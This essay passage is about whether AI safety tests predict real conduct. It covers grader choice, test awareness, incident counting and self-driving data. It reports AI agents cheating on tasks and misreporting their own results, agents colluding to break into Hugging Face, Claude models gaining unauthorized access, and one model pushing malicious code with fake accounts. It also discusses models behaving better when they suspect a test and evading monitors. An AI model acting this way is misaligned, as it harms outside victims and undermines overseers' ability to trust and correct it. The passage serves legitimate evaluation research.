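Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest a way to test a surrogate before relying on it. They study how much AI helps people do harm, but the method would also suit agents. Researchers map tasks by how similar they are. Before using a safe task to draw conclusions about a dangerous one farther away on the map, they check that it predicts results on other tasks within a set distance. The standard might be, for example, explaining more than 25 percent of the variation in new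 data, which means a correlation above .5. With agents, testers could check whether cheating for points predicts deleting a colleague's file, and whether that predicts disabling a security monitor in a simulation. The last step, to a real catastrophe, would still be an extrapolation, like extending a curve from near-collisions to collisions.

### How much the score depends on the grader

Laboratories collect too many replies and actions for people to read, so the grader that decides whether each one is harmful is usually another language model with written instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the choice of grader affects the result. They took five benchmarks of harmful requests that all draw on the usage policies of major AI providers, and separated each into its prompts and its scorer (the grading model, its instructions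 and its scale). They then tested 13 openly available models with all 25 combinations of prompts and scorer.

Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer, so any difference between scorers comes from the grading. The table gives the average share of answers to one benchmark's prompts that each scorer marked as unsafe.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Answers marked unsafe |
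|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A score of 4 or 5 for violating policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

The same answers score as eight times as dangerous under one scoring rule as under another. A developer who could choose the scoring rule could therefore report a much safer result without changing the model.

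Changing the scorer typically shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation in that rate was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across sets of prompts. But the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive. They could not tell whether the grading model, the instructions or the cutoff was responsible, because they always changed these together.

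A strict scorer and a lenient one could still rank models in the same order, and they mostly did for the safest and least safe models. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. One model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the benchmark and scorer. A buyer needs a careful test mainly to choose between two models in the middle, where these rankings are least reliable.

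Khan and Hadfield-Menell also used a classic method for checking construct validity. If benchmarks measure how a model handles private information, for example, their privacy rankings of models should be similar, and more similar to one another than a single benchmark's privacy ranking is to its rankings for other harms. Fraud rankings met this standard, with an average correlation of .84 between benchmarks and .81 between categories within a benchmark. For privacy the figures were .29 and .69, so the choice of benchmark affected the rankings more than the kind of harm did. Even the fraud result is weak support for a distinct skill in handling fraud, because correlations above .8 both within and between benchmarks would also appear if all of them mostly measured a general willingness to refuse.

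The 13 models are small, and the benchmarks test replies rather than actions. It is easier to determine whether an agent deleted a file than whether a reply is harmful. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld found an AI judge highly effective at detecting cheating on programming tasks in unambiguous cases. Runs are harder to grade when the agent did something questionable and described it misleadingly. In the tests on LessWrong, peralice skimmed the runs the graders had flagged and at first took them for false alarms, because Fable 5.2's account of its work was so plausible. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

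Rare misconduct makes grading errors more damaging. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.5 percent of 100,000 runs, and the grader catches 80 percent of cheats but also flags 1 percent of honest runs. It flags 400 real cheats and 995 honest runs, so the reported rate is 1.4 percent and most of the reported cheats are false. If the tester knows the grader's error rates, a standard formula recovers the true rate:

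true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Here this gives 0.0040/0.79, or 0.5 percent. But if the tester assumed a false positive rate of 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent, the estimate would fall by half. A score as low as Astra's could come entirely from a grader wrongly flagging 0.8 percent of honest runs.

Human review can remove false positives, because reviewers only have to read the flagged runs. Missed cheats are harder to find. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its tool found in past evaluations, but it warns that the tool may have missed others. AISI checked its automated monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, and treats the monitor's rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable if false positives are very rare. However, this check can't measure how often the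 monitor misses cheats that people also miss.

Finding no cheating is also weaker evidence if the grader misses some cheats. If it catches 80 percent of them, 1,000 independent runs without a detection count as only 800, and the upper bound on the cheating rate rises from 0.3 to about 0.4 percent. If it never catches a certain kind of cheat, no number of runs can limit how often that kind might occur. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program, rather than a grader's opinion, can determine when an agent uses one. This makes the count much more reliable for the planted loopholes, but the program can't count cheats that the designer didn't think of.

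### Test awareness

An AI model may recognize or suspect that it is being evaluated, which researchers call test awareness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that test awareness is increasing, and warn that a sophisticated agent that is aware of a test might avoid conduct that testers would object to. This would make the results misleading even if the test were realistic.

Personnel psychologists face a similar problem in the gap between maximum and typical performance. Maximum performance is what people do when they know someone is assessing them and they try their hardest, usually for a short time, while typical performance is what they do on an ordinary day. A learner driver who checks the mirrors constantly during a driving test may hardly look at them a year later, so weeks of dashcam footage can reveal more than a single test.

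People may behave better on a test than in daily life, but a validator can still check what the test predicts. Every candidate knows that the driving test is a test, so all the scores reflect best behavior, and a follow-up study can measure how well best behavior predicts crashes. AI models differ in how often they suspect a test and in how they respond. If one model cheats less than another, or a new model cheats less than an old one, it may be more honest or only more likely to suspect a test.

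A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the result only if it changes what the model does. The best way to check is to run the same task with and without a statement that it is a test. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior to a scenario on which Fable 5.2 often cheated, the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. This was one scenario, chosen because the line had seemed especially revealing in earlier work, so the size of the effect may not be typical. An explicit announcement is also a stronger cue than a model's own suspicion.

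The effect could be large if it did generalize. Suppose a model cheats 7 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 34 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95 percent of evaluation runs but only 10 percent of real tasks, it would cheat in about 8 percent of evaluation runs and 31 percent of real tasks. A tester who saw only the evaluation would underestimate the rate of cheating in real tasks by a factor of almost four.

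Test awareness also reduces what a clean result can show. If a model mentions suspecting a test in 950 of 1,000 clean runs, at most 50 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its misconduct rate when it doesn't suspect a test is then 6 percent instead of 0.3 percent. The bound may be higher still, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

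A model that often suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave worse in real use. It might treat any unusual opportunity to do harm as a possible test, and so hold back in real use too. Testers would need to know how often the model has the same suspicion during real work, and what it does when it is confident that the situation is real. More realistic scenarios help answer the second question, but each new model may be better than the last at noticing artificial details.

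### Finding faults and checking repairs

These weaknesses matter most when someone uses a good score as proof of safety. A bad result needs much less supporting evidence to be useful. When an agent deletes another team's file and doesn't report it, the developer has found a fault worth fixing, even if the overall cheating rate doesn't predict catastrophes. Test awareness also weakens such evidence less, since a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test is unlikely to behave better when it doesn't.

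Comparisons between models are fairer than comparisons between surgeons because every model can face the same scenarios, while surgeons have different patients and hospitals. A difference as large as the one between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is also too big for most grading errors to reverse. But differences on a test apply only to the conduct it covers. According to Faisal, Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on cheating but were among the strongest at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in material the models were reading. A company should give most weight to the test that resembles the job it has in mind.

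The greatest advantage is that a developer can retrain an agent and test it again on the same scenarios, whereas a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient with better judgment. Repeating a test also shows how successive versions differ. In the scenario that peralice used, the cheating rate without the added line was 57 percent for Fable 5.1 and 34 percent for Fable 5.2. Testers also need scenarios that the developer has never seen, to learn whether the model has improved in general or only on familiar ones. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. Efroni similarly checks whether warnings in an agent's instructions prevent only the cheats they describe or others as well.

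## Comparing AI test results with conduct in use

Checking a safety test against conduct in use requires a record of what AI systems did after release. The best such record is for self-driving cars, because their developers know how many miles the cars have driven, a US federal order requires the developers to report crashes, and police grade injuries on a common scale. There is no comparable record yet for general AI agents, which write software and do office work.

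### Self-driving cars on public roads

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, estimates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The estimate amounts to applying the rule of three to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

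Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent lower, a study with 80 percent power would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so detecting a 20 percent improvement in injuries would take only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test driving before release. They recommended adding simulations and pilot programs, with regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

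Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Its successor, Waymo, reports on its safety data page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost RAND's minimum, but it doesn't refute RAND's conclusion, because Waymo drove those miles while running a taxi service, not while testing before release.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same five metropolitan areas, and weights the human figures toward the districts where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. They include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

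| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The last row has a wide 95 percent interval because it is based on only three crashes. That count is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be between 85 and 99 percent, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

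Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for crashes that drivers don't report to the police, using a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. It doesn't adjust the other two rows, so they probably understate the difference. In an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so these results may not hold elsewhere.

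None of these figures shows how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would be barely distinguishable from luck. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference, and it doesn't publish deaths separately from serious injuries. A single death would raise RAND's minimum from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If Waymo's cars killed people at a fifth of the human rate, they would still have only a 55 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The national rate may also be the wrong comparison for city streets, since human drivers' rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

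For now, the case that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths depends on surrogate outcomes and simulation. Serious injuries are a fairly good surrogate, because a slightly harder impact can make such an injury fatal. But the reduction in injury crashes is 96 percent at intersections and only 48 percent for rear-end crashes, so the effect on deaths depends on which types of crash kill people.

Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. However, simulating crashes that humans caused can't reveal a fatal mistake that only software would make.

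Waymo treats its crash record as a check on its approval process, in which every new version of the software must meet set criteria before release. The record shows that approved versions were safe on average, but it can't show that versions with worse test results crash more, because versions that failed never carried passengers. Licensing tests have the same limitation when people who fail don't drive.

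Waymo pools data from all its software versions because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes in each. If the newest version had driven a tenth of the total miles (an invented share), human drivers would be expected to have about six serious crashes over the same distance. If the newest version had none, that would be convincing evidence that it was safer than people. But earlier versions would be expected to have only about 0.3, so the absence of crashes would be almost no evidence of whether the newest version was safer than the one before.

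### Incidents involving general agents

For general agents, people rely much more on tests done before release, and these have become harder to trust. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

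Since that report came out in February 2026, developers have disclosed incidents that might serve as outcome data. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

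Incidents like these could be the equivalent of near-crashes, and breaking into another company's computers is closer to the feared harm than most cheating on tasks is. But an agent that breaks in to find out how a test is scored may have no reason to break in during ordinary work.

Many of the best-documented incidents also happened during tests that reached the outside world, so they aren't quite conduct in use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all in cybersecurity evaluations from the same outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models also lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.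 Such break-ins are serious for the victims, but the models may have believed that the systems they entered were simulated.

### Runs, reporting and severity

To calculate an incident rate, a validator needs to know how many runs the incidents came from. OpenAI's 19 cases could be 19 in a million runs or 19 in a billion. Anthropic gives more information than most. It searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It then discovered a fourth in a set that this search had missed, so it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe.

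The table compares these figures with results from AISI's tests. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the tests. AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found actions outside the permitted scope in 10 runs, nine of which involved Claude Mythos 5.

| Events | Number of transcripts or runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | 481 million of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
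| The three that Anthropic found first | 141,000 with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's runs with Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI's runs with the six other models | 79 | 1 in 79 |

Much of the wide range comes from differences in opportunity. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no chance to break into anything, so including them lowers the rate without showing what the model does when it has the chance. AISI gave its models both a hacking task and a working internet connection. The two organizations also counted different things, since a model can exceed the scope of a test without breaking into a system. The most relevant denominator for predicting conduct in use would be the number of real jobs in which an agent had a comparable opportunity, but neither source gives that number.

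Counting agents or actions instead of separate events can make the evidence look stronger than it is. AISI's 10 runs contained 19 out-of-scope actions, but an agent that has broken one rule may be more likely to break the next. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident could read one another's messages. If the correlation between their decisions was 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as two independent agents, according to the design effect formula. A validator should probably count the break-in as one event.

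Reporting is also incomplete, and nobody knows by how much. Anthropic's large scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. It found all four known incidents again, but this is only slightly reassuring, because a scan that catches 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. The evidence is even weaker if Anthropic designed the scan with those incidents in mind.

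Two independent searches would give a better estimate. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 incidents, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first reviewer's incidents, so the second reviewer's 10 are probably about two-thirds of the total. This puts the total at about 15, of which the two reviewers together have found 14. The method works only if the incidents one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to find. If both reviewers rely on the agent's own logs, they will both miss any incident the agent kept out of those logs.

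So far, agents have rarely managed to hide misconduct. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, says recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. In one OpenAI case, an agent used the internet's address system to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. Rein warns that records are useful only if the agent can't tamper with them. If agents learn to hide misconduct, the number of reported incidents could fall while the real number rises.

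Different developers' incidents are also hard to compare without a common scale of severity. In a June progress report, METR (2026) plotted incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and one for how deceptive it was. Both scales measure conduct, unlike police injury grades, which measure harm. Conduct may be the better measure for checking a test of judgment, because harm depends partly on luck, as it did for Snow's taxi drivers. But to rate conduct, someone has to decide what the agent knew, and two reviewers could easily disagree about that. A regulator would also want a separate measure of harm.

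Public understanding of these events depends on what companies choose to release and on a few outside investigations. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter, METR's president, said that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems do. Crash investigators have had similar information about crashes for decades, largely because governments required it.

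### Replaying an incident

AISI's most serious incident occurred in July 2026, during a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

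AISI then recreated the situation, changed some details and ran it again, which no investigator of a surgical death can do. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports the results. In one version, AISI told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but this didn't lower the rate of attacks. Yet when AISI asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, which is another example of the gap between models' answers and their conduct.

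The replay weakens an innocent explanation of the original incident, that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. If that mistake had been the main cause, correcting it should have made attacks less common. The model might not have believed the correction, since a fictional scenario could include the same sentence. Still, the result is more informative than anything in the transcript of the first run, because AISI changed one fact and could see whether the model's behavior changed.

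A replay can also produce enough data to compare two conditions reliably. Detecting a fall in the attack rate from 20 to 10 percent, with 80 percent power, takes about 200 runs under each condition. A laboratory can complete these runs in days, while a typical colon surgeon takes 11 years to do 200 operations, each on a different patient.

AISI also ran newer Claude models through the scenario. These models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or test awareness. Attack rates alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

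When testers replay a scenario because a model behaved badly in it, that model is almost bound to look worse than others. If two models each attack in 5 of 100 scenarios, and their failures are unrelated, the newer model has only a 5 percent chance of attacking in a scenario where the older one did. It will usually look much safer, although the two are equally dangerous overall. Testers can reduce this bias by also running the older model through scenarios in which the newer one failed.

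### What an earlier model's record is worth

If developers could apply one model's record to the next, they would gradually accumulate evidence, as Waymo does by pooling the records of its software versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar argument about misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend. It claims, among other things, that experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones.

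The argument has some force, because a developer often builds successive models by similar methods. But a new version of Waymo's software still only drives a car, while a new general model may do work that its predecessor couldn't. It may also detect opportunities for harm that the earlier model didn't. The *Risk Report* itself lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

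Even a small chance that a new model behaves differently from an earlier one can matter more than the earlier model's long clean record. Suppose the earlier model completed a million independent runs without causing harm, so the upper bound on its rate of harm is 3 in a million. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the new model is different enough to cause harm in 1 percent of runs. (Both percentages are invented.) The expected rate for the new model is then at least 5 in 10,000, over 150 times the bound for the old one. The developer would learn much more from a few hundred realistic runs of the new model than from another million clean runs of the old one, which would hardly change this estimate.

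Anthropic also relies on direct assessments of its current models and on its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment. Several lines of evidence are better than one, but they can share errors, as a panel of experts can. For example, if models behave well mainly when they suspect a test, both the earlier models' record and the current assessment will look too good, and a reader who treats the two as independent will be overconfident.

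### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

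Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability may be a good reason to deploy a model, but it is not evidence of good judgment, and it stops being a reason once models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

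A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the methods would often report low risk even when the risk was high. Suppose they would report low risk 95 percent of the time when the risk was low and 60 percent of the time when it was high. A report of low risk would then multiply the odds of high risk by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, which would lower a 10 percent probability of high risk only to about 7 percent. These percentages are invented because nobody has a set of models with known catastrophic risk on which to measure the real ones.

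In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, from AI systems that automate AI research. METR had access to extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, limited capabilities may soon no longer be a reason to think the risk is low.

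### Whether scores before release predict later incidents

The most direct check on AI safety tests would be to correlate models' scores before release with their incidents afterward, as researchers have done with hazard perception scores and crashes. None of the incident reports and reviews above makes this comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The field also seems hardly ready to make it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the benchmarks companies report.

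The small number of models is a serious obstacle. If AI safety scores predicted incidents as well as medical situational judgment tests predict later performance (a correlation of about .32), researchers would need about 74 models to detect the relationship with 80 percent power. A correlation of .5 would still require 29. These figures assume a continuous outcome, but most models would have no publicly known incidents, so the number needed would be higher. Running each model a million more times before release would make its score more precise but would not add models to the comparison.

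Researchers would also have to allow for how much people used each model and what they used it for. A popular model that works unsupervised on company servers will have more incidents than an obscure one that only answers questions, even if the popular model has better judgment. Developers may also add safeguards to models with bad scores, or not release them. If the safeguards work, a model with a bad score could have few incidents, which would make an accurate test look useless.

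A developer could get around the shortage of models by comparing different kinds of task within one model. It could divide the model's work into, say, 100 kinds of task and compare how often the model misbehaves on each in tests before release with how often monitoring finds misconduct on each in real use. Differences in training between models wouldn't confuse the result, and there would be 100 points to compare instead of a handful. A strong correlation would show that the tests identify the kinds of work in which that model needs more supervision, provided that monitoring detects misconduct equally well in every kind of task. It wouldn't show that the tests can identify the more dangerous of two models.
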